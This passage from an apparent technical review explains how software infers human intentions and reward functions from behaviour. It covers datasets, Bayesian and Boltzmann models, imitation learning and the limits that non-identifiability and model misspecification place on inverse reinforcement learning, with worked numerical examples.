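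### Stated intentions and synthetic ones

In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) used intentions that participants had labelled themselves. Their goal is for phones to offer help before the user asks. They obtained data from a smartphone manufacturer that had recorded 90 people in March and April 2024. Whenever a participant switched apps, a box appeared asking what they wanted to do in the new one. The phone then recorded their actions until the next switch. This produced 13,149 stated intentions, which should include some that participants failed to carry out, because they stated them before acting.

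The participants' answers have the usual weaknesses of prompted reports, and a single answer had to cover everything a person did in an app. Someone also rewrote the answers as short task descriptions before Yan and colleagues received them, so the labels are not always in the participants' own words.

Yan and colleagues used these statements to test how well language models could infer intentions from phone use. Each model read descriptions of a series of actions, divided the actions into groups and described the intention behind each group. The score was the cosine similarity between the model's description and the participant's. GPT-4o scored 0.25 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.32, while the best of the smaller models that Yan and colleagues trained on their dataset scored 0.50. Both commercial models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

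Yan and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the model had grouped the actions correctly, and found that most of the low similarity scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. For instance, a model might write "order coffee" for someone who wanted a latte without ice. A similarity of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the model was right half the time. Two of the trained models grouped every action correctly, but this was probably easy because, in the real recordings, a new intention begins whenever the person switches apps, and the action descriptions name the app.

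A language model invented the other 59,362 intentions in the dataset (82% of the total) to suit user profiles, some summarised from the real participants' histories and some made up. A software agent then carried out each intention on a simulated Android phone. These labels record exactly what the agent was told to do. But a model trained on them learns how the agent uses a phone, and people may hesitate or change their minds in ways the agent doesn't.

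Yan and colleagues then had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, check whether the agent had achieved each goal, and they discarded 8,848 attempts that failed. This removed faulty data, but also nearly all the unfulfilled intentions. People in the synthetic part of the dataset seem to achieve whatever they set out to do, which is the bias that Hung and colleagues warned about.

Ten students rated the realism of 30 real and 60 synthetic intentions on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. The real intentions averaged 4.19, compared with 3.91 for synthetic ones based on a real participant's profile and 3.55 for those based on a made-up profile. Yan and colleagues call this a limited check, and it covers only about one in a thousand of the synthetic intentions. Rating intentions one at a time also can't show whether the set has a realistic mix, because a thousand coffee orders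 could each look realistic even if hardly anyone uses a phone to order coffee.

The synthetic data still seems to have been useful for training. A model trained only on intentions from made-up profiles scored 0.35 for similarity, compared with 0.49 when trained on the real and synthetic data together. Yan and colleagues could make this comparison because they tested only on real participants' data. If the test had also included synthetic intentions, a model could have raised its score by learning to match another language model's predictions of what people want.

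## Fitting a model that links intent to behaviour

Before fitting a model, a builder has to decide which intentions it can represent. In the latent-variable formula, these are the values that z can take. The model can never infer any other intention, however much data it has.

### Choosing the set of intentions

Most builders write a fixed list of possible intentions. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) compares 107 models that estimate drivers' intentions, most of which give each item on such a list a probability. The items may be routes through a junction, lane changes, or the gap in traffic that a merging driver is aiming for. Some models shorten the list to suit the place, so that "turn left" is an option only where there is a road on the left. According to the review, a model does better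 when its list matches what drivers do, and its accuracy also depends on how many items there are and how easy they are to tell apart.

A fixed list of intentions is easy to label and score, and it suits a system that can respond in only a few ways. In a car that can only brake or keep going, it is of little use to know whether a pedestrian is heading for the bakery or the bank. But if the list for the woman at the bus stop contains only "cross" and "wait for the bus", the model cannot represent that she is looking for a taxi.

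Free text, which Yan and colleagues collected from phone users, removes that restriction. However, scoring it requires a measure of similarity, and a sentence must be translated into actions before a planner can use it. It is also hard to assign probabilities without a list of possible intents over which they sum to one.

A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, so it can represent how much a person wants something as well as what she wants. This suits preferences that involve a trade-off, such as how far out of her way someone will go to keep a full cup away from a laptop. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function can represent far more intentions than a short list can, but annotators would struggle to label them, since few people could say how many seconds they would spend to protect a laptop.

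The last option is to let software find the categories. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a study by Zhao and colleagues in which software looked for hidden states that would explain the order in which people cooking together did things, then grouped the sequences of states into strategies. This method needs no intent labels and may reveal distinctions that nobody had thought of. But the categories come without names and may have nothing to do with intent. For example, software that sorts reaching movements into two groups might separate left-handed from right-handed people.

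### Two routes from behaviour to intent

With the set chosen, a builder can train a classifier, which goes straight from the observed behaviour to a probability for each intent. For example, Tsitos and colleagues, whose work Hoffman and colleagues review, tracked people's wrists during 400 reaches for one of four object positions and trained several kinds of classifier to name the position. The other route is to model how people with each intention behave, then use Bayes' rule to reason backwards:

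p(z | a, o) = p(a | o, z) p(z | o) / p(a | o)

The numerator is the behaviour model multiplied by the probability of the intention before the action. The denominator is the overall probability of the action, which makes the probabilities of the possible intentions add up to one.

The second route can work without intent labels if the builder assumes a behaviour model. In an assembly task that Hoffman and colleagues describe, Zanchettin and Rocco assumed that people's hands follow paths with as little curvature as possible. Their software calculates such a path to each target and compares its direction with the hand's direction of movement. It assigns a higher probability to targets whose paths match more closely.

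Hoffman and colleagues consider Bayesian methods efficient and easy to interpret, because their assumptions are written down, but sensitive to those assumptions and to the starting probabilities. Classifiers, especially neural networks, can learn complicated relationships that nobody would have written down, such as how a pedestrian shifts her weight before stepping out. But they need a lot of good training data, which is hard to collect about people, and large ones are difficult or impossible to interpret. A classifier is also limited by its labels, so one trained on PIE predicts what viewers of the video would say about a pedestrian's intention.

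The routes also differ in how easily they can be adapted. If someone puts a fifth object on the table, Zanchettin and Rocco's method needs only its position, whereas a classifier with four outputs needs new examples and more training. The starting probabilities are also easier to change in a Bayesian model. People grasped the bottle to pour half the time in the laboratory but 5% of the time at home, so the model's builder replaces 0.5 with 0.05. A classifier learns the laboratory frequencies during training, so its builder has to correct the output by multiplying the odds of pouring by 0.05 / 0.95. This correction works only if the classifier's probabilities were accurate in the laboratory.

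Builders can combine the two. In another study that Hoffman and colleagues review, Haninger and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each goal in a task where a person and a robot handled an object together. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the force the person applied.

### The Boltzmann model

Many systems that use Bayes' rule share one behaviour model, the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people usually choose good actions for their goal but sometimes choose worse ones, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. If Q(o, a, z) is the value of action a in situation o for a person with intention z, then

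p(a | o, z) = exp(β Q(o, a, z)) / Σ exp(β Q(o, a′, z))

The sum in the denominator covers every action a′ that the person could have taken. The parameter β describes how reliably she picks the best one. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action.

For example, a man in a wheelchair is heading for either a door, A, or a desk, B, and both goals are equally likely at the start. At each step he can move towards A or towards B. Moving towards A is worth 1 more than moving towards B if A is his goal, and 1 less if B is. With β = 1, he moves towards A with a probability of e / (e + 1), or 73%, if A is his goal, and 27% if B is. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.7, so each step towards A multiplies the odds that A is his goal by 2.7. In general, each step towards A multiplies these odds by e^β.

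After three steps towards A, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.95. If β is 0.3, the same three steps give odds of e^0.9, or about 2.5 to 1, and a probability of 0.71. It would then take ten steps to reach 0.95. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If he goes to the door only 5% of the time, three steps with β = 1 raise the probability of A to only 0.51.

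A builder can estimate β by assigning people goals and recording how they move. If people told to go to A move towards it in 73% of their steps, β is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If they do so in 57%, β is about 0.3. Jain found that a value fitted to a person's own practice trials works better than one taken from somebody else. In this example, the difference between two people could change the answer from 0.95 to 0.71.

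Researchers can use the model to fit a reward function in the same way. Suppose a woman carrying a full cup can walk close to a laptop or take a path that is two seconds longer. Her reward function subtracts 1 for each second and w for passing close to the laptop, so the longer path's reward is w − 2 higher. If she takes it 73% of the time and β is 1, then w − 2 = 1, and keeping clear of the laptop is worth three seconds to her. If β is 0.5, the same choices imply that it is worth four seconds.

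Researchers often apply the Boltzmann model to whole paths instead of single steps. They then have to decide which paths the person could have taken. Hoffman and colleagues cite work by Jonnavittula and Losey, who account for how a disability limits a person's ability to demonstrate a task. Without that adjustment, a robot could mistake the best path a user could manage for the one she preferred.

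Adding evidence at every step also makes a model slow to detect a change of goal. Brown and colleagues note that recursive methods, which update the previous estimate at each step, can keep useful old information but may have trouble discarding it. After ten steps towards the door with β = 1, the odds for the door are about 22,000 to 1, and the man would have to take ten steps the other way before the desk became equally likely. Allowing a 10% chance of a changed goal at each step, as Jain and Argall did, caps the probability of the door at about 94%, and two steps the other way then bring it down to 40%. Methods that recalculate the estimate from only the last few observations also discard old evidence quickly, but random movements affect them more.

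Some models discard the probabilities and output only the most likely intention. After three steps with β = 0.3, such a model would output A and drop the 29% chance of B. Other models keep the probabilities and estimate them jointly for several people, which Brown and colleagues recommend for cases such as merging onto a motorway. When two drivers want the same gap, each may have a 50% chance of giving way. If their choices were independent, there would be a 25% chance that neither gives way, but drivers respond to each other, so the real figure may be much lower.

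### Learning intents and behaviour together

*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) presents an imitation learning method for builders who have few labels and don't want to assume a behaviour model. In imitation learning, software learns to act like the people in a set of demonstrations. IDIL learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action for a given situation and intent, and a model of how the intent changes from one moment to the next.

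Fitting starts with rough versions of two models, one of which intents people have in a given situation and one of how they act on those intents. It then alternates between two stages. The first assumes the current models are correct and finds the most likely sequence of intents behind each demonstration. The second treats those intents as labels and adjusts both models so that a simulated person would have the same intents and take the same actions in the same situations about as often as the demonstrators did. The improved models produce better guesses at the intents, and the two stages repeat, much as in the Dawid–Skene method.

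A simplified example shows how this can work without labels. Two groups of people cross a room with a red box at one end and a green box at the other. People in one group take nine of their ten steps towards the red box, and people in the other group take two. The initial guesses are that people with intent 1 step towards the red box 60% of the time and people with intent 2 do so 40% of the time. Under these guesses, taking nine of ten steps towards the red box is about 26 times as likely with intent 1 as with intent 2, while taking two is about 11 times as likely with intent 2 as with intent 1. The first stage therefore separates the groups correctly, and the second changes the guesses to 90% and 20%, which stay the same in further rounds.

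If the starting guesses had been swapped, the red group would have ended up with intent 2, because the recordings don't determine which intent has which number. A few labelled demonstrations fix the numbering. They can also keep the software from reaching a poor solution. This is a risk because Seo and Unhelkar prove only that IDIL reaches a local optimum, and only if each adjustment is small and certain approximations hold.

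IDIL was tested on simulated tasks, first with no intent labels and then with labels for 20% of the demonstrations. In some tasks, an agent visits several landmarks in any order, and its intent is the landmark it is heading for. In others, the agent carries boxes to a truck, alone or with a robot. The table compares IDIL with IQ-Learn, the imitation method that IDIL builds on, which does not model intents. A higher reward is better.

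| Task | Demonstrator | Demonstrator's reward | IQ-Learn | IDIL, no labels | IDIL, 20% labelled | Intents right, 20% labelled | Intents right by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | Program | 22.3 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 93% | 33% |
| Five landmarks | Program | 40.1 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 | 83% | 20% |
| Boxes, alone | Program | −46.8 | −45.7 | −45.5 | −46.0 | 62% | 25% |
| Boxes, with a robot | People | −67.6 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 | 60% | 20% |

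IDIL's advantage was largest with the landmarks, where demonstrators in the same place often went in opposite directions. IDIL could attribute these directions to different intents, but IQ-Learn could not account for them. The labels helped most with four landmarks, raising the reward from 13.6 to 24.6, compared with 29.1 for the demonstrator.

The results are weaker for human demonstrations, which matter most for modelling people. Only one task used them, with 44 for training and 22 for testing, so labelling 20% of the training set means labelling about nine demonstrations. IDIL identified the intent correctly 60% of the time, three times the chance rate but far below its accuracy with the landmarks. That 60% also measures only agreement with people's labels, whereas the programs' intents are known exactly. IQ-Learn earned slightly more reward in this task without representing intents, so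 a model's success at a task is poor evidence that it has the intents right. Seo and Unhelkar report accuracy at inferring intents only for models that had some labels, so it is also unclear how much the labels improved it.

IDIL was also given four possible intents in a set of simulated-robot tasks, most of which had no known variation in intent. It did about as well as IQ-Learn. This is reassuring about performance, but it means a model can fit demonstrations well with four intents when there may have been only one.

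The set of intents must be finite and known in advance. A long list slows the first stage, because the number of comparisons at each time step is the square of the number of intents. Five intents require 25 comparisons, while the 400 screen squares that Wilson and colleagues used as possible cursor targets would require 160,000.

### Intents from a vision-language model

Builders without labels can also get them from a model already trained on large amounts of images and text. Lee, Mo and Han (2026) did this in *Act with Intent* for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "put the spoon on the towel". These robots learn mainly by copying demonstrated movements, and Lee and colleagues wanted them to learn the purpose of each movement as well.

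The demonstrations were divided into segments of about 1.6 seconds. A vision-language model, called the teacher, received the instruction, a rough description of the movements and a video of each segment, and wrote a sentence about what the movement achieved. The robot's own model, the student, then learned to predict the teacher's interpretation from the instruction, the current camera image and the robot's joint positions. The main training target was the teacher's internal representation, a set of numbers produced while it processed its inputs. The sentence and the final image were additional targets. After training, the robot runs without the teacher.

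These targets are part observer label and part hindsight label, because the teacher judges the behaviour after seeing the whole segment.

On four simulated tabletop tasks, the method raised one robot model's success rate from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of this gain came from putting an aubergine in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three tasks improved by an average of 7 percentage points. Success rose from 64.1% to 70.3% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and from 62.0% to 68.7% with real robot arms. A second robot model improved by 6.5 points on each set of simulated tasks.

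Lee and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the teacher's interpretation or just from the extra training. In one evaluation on the tabletop tasks, the original model succeeded 61.5% of the time. The success rate was 57.0% when they added the same kind of internal representation without training it to match the teacher, and 68.0% when they used the final image as the target instead. It was 76.0% with the teacher's interpretation alone and 85.5% with the full method. The robot also relied on the representation when acting. Replacing part of its content with content from a different task cut success to 45.2%, compared with 84.5% when the replacement came from the same task.

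With Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, success fell to 54.5%, lower than with no teacher. This teacher's representations barely varied from one segment to the next, so the student could match them fairly well by always predicting nearly the same thing. A builder can measure this variation before training and reject such a teacher. But a teacher whose representations vary can still get the intent wrong. If someone operating a robot arm moves a cup aside to reach a spoon, the teacher might write that the cup is now nearer the plate, which is true but isn't why the operator moved it.

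The method can't detect such a mistake. Lee and colleagues write that it has "no notion of an intent being wrong" and no way to revise a target when later events contradict it. They also used only successful demonstrations, so the student gets no examples of what someone was trying to do when an attempt failed. The better success rates therefore show that the teacher's interpretations are useful for training robots, but they could be useful even if they often differ from the demonstrators' intentions. Software generated the demonstrations for the kitchen tasks, so there was no human intention to compare the interpretations with.

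The student is also difficult to inspect, because it represents intent as numbers. Lee and colleagues trained another network to turn these numbers back into sentences, then compared the sentences with the teacher's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.69 for naming the right objects and 0.43 for the right verbs. A person reading the sentences would often learn which object was involved but not what the robot was supposed to do with it.

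### Intents from a designer's hierarchy

Researchers can also decide in advance which intentions go with which actions and generate the labels from those rules. Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences*, built a dataset this way from short recordings of 58 separate actions, such as drinking water. They grouped the actions into 39 activities, 28 short-term intentions and 8 long-term ones, such as a morning routine. Software then joined 4 to 17 clips of the same person into a plausible sequence and assigned the labels. The people in the recordings had not performed these sequences, so a label such as "morning routine" does not describe an intention they had.

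Such a hierarchy lets a model represent a purpose at several levels at once. It can also allow for ambiguity, since walking away may be part of a friendly departure or may follow a hostile encounter. During training, Soleimani and colleagues penalised predictions that broke the hierarchy's rules, such as an activity with no matching intention. The strongest penalty raised the share of predictions consistent with the hierarchy to 78.8%, while accuracy at naming the actions stayed at about 87%.

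Soleimani and colleagues warn that this consistency is not independent evidence of reasoning, because the labels and the rules come from the same design. A model can become more consistent by learning how the designer thinks actions and intentions fit together, whether or not people's intentions work that way. The researchers also wrote 22 rules about the same hierarchy but did not use them to build the sequences or train the models. On the ten rules they could check against the models' predictions, the penalty left the violation rate essentially unchanged, at about 11%.

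## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the intent, and what wrong assumptions cost

More data may not fix two problems with inferring intent. The first is a lack of identifiability, where several intentions explain everything a person does equally well, so watching her for longer would not reveal the right one. The second is misspecification, where the person fits none of the intentions and behaviour models that the builder considered. The software may still assign high confidence to one of these wrong answers.

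### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

The woman carrying a full cup has a reward function that subtracts 1 for each second and w for passing close to a laptop. If she always takes the safer path, which is two seconds longer, any w above 2 explains what she does. The longest delay she would accept to protect the laptop could be three seconds or three minutes.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem the paper calls degeneracy and treats as a key issue for its methods. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good.

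Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the numbers but not what the person prefers. Watching her in other situations reduces the rest. If she still avoids the laptop when the detour takes five seconds, but not when it takes ten, then w is between 5 and 10.

Occasional mistakes are informative too. Under the Boltzmann model, her choices about a two-second detour cannot distinguish β = 1 and w = 3 from β = 0.5 and w = 4. Her choices about a four-second detour can, because she would take it 27% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. It offers a resolution for problems with entropy regularisation, where an agent is rewarded for varying its actions.

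### A rational person and her opposite

So far, we have assumed that the woman's choices serve her aims, at least roughly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what software could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which represents her wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is therefore p(R), and software that sees only the behaviour has to work out both R and p.

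They then define an opposite planner, −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If the reward function is also reversed, the two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A woman who wants to keep a laptop dry, and is good at it, behaves exactly like a woman who wants to soak it but always does the worst thing for that goal. Both would take the same path in every room, so watching them in more rooms would not show which goal each one has.

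The same thing can happen with the man in the wheelchair, whose goal is either a door or a desk. With β = 1, three steps towards the door raised the probability that it was his goal to 0.95. But he would be just as likely to take those steps if his goal were the desk and β were −1, a value that makes worse actions more likely. The 0.95 therefore comes partly from assuming that β is positive. If the builder had treated β = 1 and β = −1 as equally likely, the probability would be 0.50, however many steps the man took towards the door.

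That assumption is sensible for wheelchair users in general, but it can fail in particular cases. A new user of a robot arm may think pushing the joystick forward raises the arm when it actually lowers it. Until she notices, every command on that axis will move the arm in the opposite direction to the one she wants.

Simplicity gives software little reason to prefer the ordinary explanation, a planner p with a reward function R, over the explanation that reverses both, −p with −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding a couple of minus signs turns a program for p and R into one for −p and −R, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

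Other absurd pairs are even simpler. One combines a reward function of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the person's behaviour. Another combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does. These pairs only have to describe her behaviour, whereas a realistic pair must also separate what she wants from her biases. Preferring simpler pairs could therefore lead away from the realistic one.

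Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in this argument. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest. They rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, but what counts as reasonable is an open problem. Still, a builder who chose a language because it favoured the right answer would be assuming something about people rather than learning it from their behaviour.

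The ambiguity matters more for systems that help people than for those that only predict what people will do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. If a car only has to forecast whether a pedestrian will step out, either theory will do. A robot that is supposed to help her needs the right one, because helping someone who wants −R means working against someone who wants R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without any assumption about the planner, whatever the robot does, she could have a reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

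### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that builders have to supply normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wants or planning that observation alone cannot establish. They note that people often judge each other irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share such assumptions. For example, most people would assume that someone who touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away did not want to be burned. A builder can write such assumptions into a model, but people may also share a mistaken one, as the annotators did when they all relied on where pedestrians were looking.

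Software might learn people's biases by watching them do many similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

A few labelled intentions can help the builder estimate β. Suppose the builder asks the man in the wheelchair to go to the door, and he moves towards it in seven of his first ten steps and away from it in the other three. Each step towards the door is e times as likely with β = 1 as with β = −1, and each step away is e times less likely. The ten steps therefore favour β = 1 by e⁴, about 55 to 1, and the builder can use that result when the man's goal is unknown.

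Like any assigned intent, this label assumes that he took on the goal. If he did the opposite of what he was told, the same steps would suggest the wrong sign for β. Asking him where he wants to go has the same weakness, because his answer is also behaviour and the builder has to assume it is honest. These assumptions are usually much safer than guessing how someone plans, but they don't reveal every bias, since he may steer carefully during the exercise and carelessly when he is late for lunch.

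### A goal that is missing from the list

Suppose the man in the wheelchair is going to a lift, C, in the corridor beyond the door, but the model's builder listed only the door and the desk as possible goals. The desk is behind him and the door is three steps ahead. As he approaches the door, the model raises the door's probability to 0.95, exactly as it would if the door were his goal.

He then goes through the door and keeps going. Both listed goals are now behind him, so each further step is a mistake whichever one he wants, and the model gives it a probability of 27% in either case. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1, so the probability that the door is his goal stays at 0.95 however far he walks. Four such steps together have a probability of about 0.5% under either goal, but Bayes' rule cancels that figure out, so a builder who wants to know how unlikely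 the behaviour was has to record it separately.

Allowing for changes of goal, as Jain and Argall did, would not solve the problem. With a 10% chance of a switch at each step, the probability that the door was his goal would be about 0.91 when he reached it and 0.67 four steps later. The remaining probability would go to the desk, although he is moving away from that too.

If the list of goals included the lift and all three goals were equally likely at the start, the door and the lift would each have a probability of 49% when he reached the door. Three steps later, the lift's probability would be 95%. Adding the lift makes the model less certain early on, as it should be, because his first three steps don't show whether he will stop at the door.

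A robot's reward function can also leave out something the user cares about. Bobu and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. Suppose the reward function includes only speed and distance from the laptop. If a user pushes the arm down because she wants the cup closer to the table, the robot can attribute the push only to those two features, and may learn a preference she doesn't have.

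### Wrong beliefs about what the person could have done

An intent model must also include a person's options, because her choice reveals a preference only among the things she could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only a flashy, expensive packet of peanuts and buys it, missing a cheaper, duller packet beside it that has more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

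Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that she values the flashy packet 1 more than the cheap one or the reverse. With β = 1, three identical purchases would raise the probability that she prefers the flashy packet from 0.50 to 0.95, just as three steps did for the door. If she never saw the cheap packet, however, she would have bought the flashy one whatever her preference, so the probability should stay at 0.50.

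Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations. A person chose the best route she could across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred from it how much she disliked lava and long journeys. The robot was sometimes wrong about which routes had been open to her. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew her real options. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

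| Routes the robot thought she had | Could she take the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

Here "the best route" means the best one that either she or the robot considered. The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

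The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping her set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel out on average over randomly chosen sets. This does not protect a particular user whose robot is consistently wrong about her.

The worst cases arise when the person has only bad options. In one example, a person could take either of two long routes through lava and chose the one with slightly less. The robot's model of her options left out the other long route and included several shorter ones with less lava, which she could not take. The robot therefore inferred that she wanted a long journey and as much lava as possible. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward function, but it resulted from the robot's mistake about her options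 and does not require anyone to act against their own aims.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that builders should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But it can still do harm, as in the peanut example, where the shopper would have preferred the cheap packet if she had noticed it (the fourth row of the table). Freedman and colleagues generated most of the sets of routes at random, so the averages don't show how often real robots would make each mistake. When they tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

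### Whether small errors stay small

No behaviour model will describe people perfectly, so builders need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred intent. Hong and colleagues found that it can, but that it won't under certain conditions.

They measured a behaviour model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of her action's real probability to the probability the model gave it. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right. If she takes the better of two actions 73% of the time and the model gives that action a probability of 57%, as when the real β is 1 and the builder assumes 0.3, the divergence is about 0.05.

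In one bad case, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1, as on a dimmer switch. She prefers low settings, but a quirk makes her greatly overvalue a tiny range of settings around 1. The builder sees her make one choice, exactly 1, and infers that she likes high settings, which is as wrong as possible. Yet the model of her behaviour is almost perfect, because the range is so narrow. If the range is a trillionth of the scale wide and the quirk makes settings in it a billion times as likely, she will choose one of them only about three times in 10,000.

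Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any dataset and any behaviour model, provided that actions vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half its maximum, no matter how small the divergence is. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions that the builder happened to record. A second demonstration from the same woman would almost certainly contain different actions.

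Their more encouraging theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. As a number in the reward function increases, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve with a single peak, and the curve must bend downwards at some minimum rate, c. An action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. For instance, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. When the condition holds for both the person and the model,

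average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

With a divergence of 0.05 and c = 10, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is no more than 0.1. With c = 0.1, the same limit rises to 1, which is useless because the number being estimated must lie between 0 and 1. The value of c matters as much as the quality of the behaviour model, and a builder who doesn't know c has no guarantee on the error.

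The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Similarly, someone might take the main road when they are in no hurry or a great hurry, and a side street otherwise.

They also derived limits on the divergence for particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. Models represent this bias with a discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The limits can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and a discount factor of 0.98 that the builder takes to be 0.97, the limit is over 600. The formula guarantees that the divergence shrinks as the two factors get closer, but not that it is small for any realistic difference.

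The experiments were more reassuring, because small divergences between the assumed model and the simulated person went with small errors in the inferred reward throughout. In some of them, Hong and colleagues used grids where a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward or risk a longer journey to a better one, and she overestimated her control or undervalued the future. In a game where the player has to land a spacecraft, they simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

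Researchers recorded ten human players of a landing game and trained software to imitate them as a group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation of the players. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

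This supports the claim that better behaviour models give better inferences, but the test was easy. The researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the correct answer, whereas a builder improving a model of real people might fix one bias and introduce another. The test also had only one unknown number, the position of the pad, and the "real" behaviour came from software that averaged over ten people.

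### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how a person can differ from each standard behaviour model without spoiling the inferred reward function. The easier of their two tests requires the same behaviour to be best under the inferred and true reward functions. The harder test requires both functions to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, which matters if the best behaviour isn't available.

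| Assumed behaviour | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann model | Any, if she takes each action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe | A wrong weight on variety |

The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person seeks reward but also gains something from keeping her actions varied. The results assume unlimited data, so they don't conflict with the earlier finding that a wrong β can change the probability of a goal from 0.95 to 0.71 after three steps.

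A wrong β is harmless only if the model can rescale all the rewards. For the woman with the cup, a builder who wrongly assumes that β is 0.5 and fixes the time penalty at 1 per second estimates w as 4 instead of 3. If the builder leaves the time penalty open and also observes four-second detours, the best fit is a penalty of 2 per second and a w of 6. Both values are doubled, so the laptop is still worth three seconds.

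None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. That paper required the inferred reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one, so it left open whether a small mistake might do only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all ways of behaving in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. They proved that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, a standard model can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5.

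For example, a woman who could stop at a café on the way home goes straight home instead, and the builder assumes a discount factor of 0.98. One reward function that fits gives 5 for going straight home and nothing for the café route. Another also gives 5 for going straight home, but subtracts 980 for entering the café and adds 1,000 for going home from it. Because the 1,000 comes a step later, it counts as 0.98 × 1,000 = 980, so the café route is again worth zero and the builder can't tell the two reward functions apart.

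If her real discount factor is 0.99, the 1,000 counts as 990, and the second reward function makes the café route worth 10. A robot using this function with her real discount factor would take her to the café, although she prefers to go straight home.

Wrong beliefs about the effects of actions cause the same problem. Suppose that a trolley pushed to the right on a slippery floor moves straight right or along one of two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Someone's behaviour on the slippery floor can't distinguish the two functions, but on a dry floor, where the trolley always goes straight, the first rewards pushing right and the second penalises it.

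Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even more damaging, because they can reverse the inferred preference. If one of two options is worth only 0.01 more to a woman than the other, then with β = 1 she chooses it 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference, she would choose it 49.75% of the time. A habit that shifts her choices by half a percentage point would therefore hide her preference or make it look like the opposite one. The same can happen with people who care strongly about things, because large rewards can nearly cancel out.

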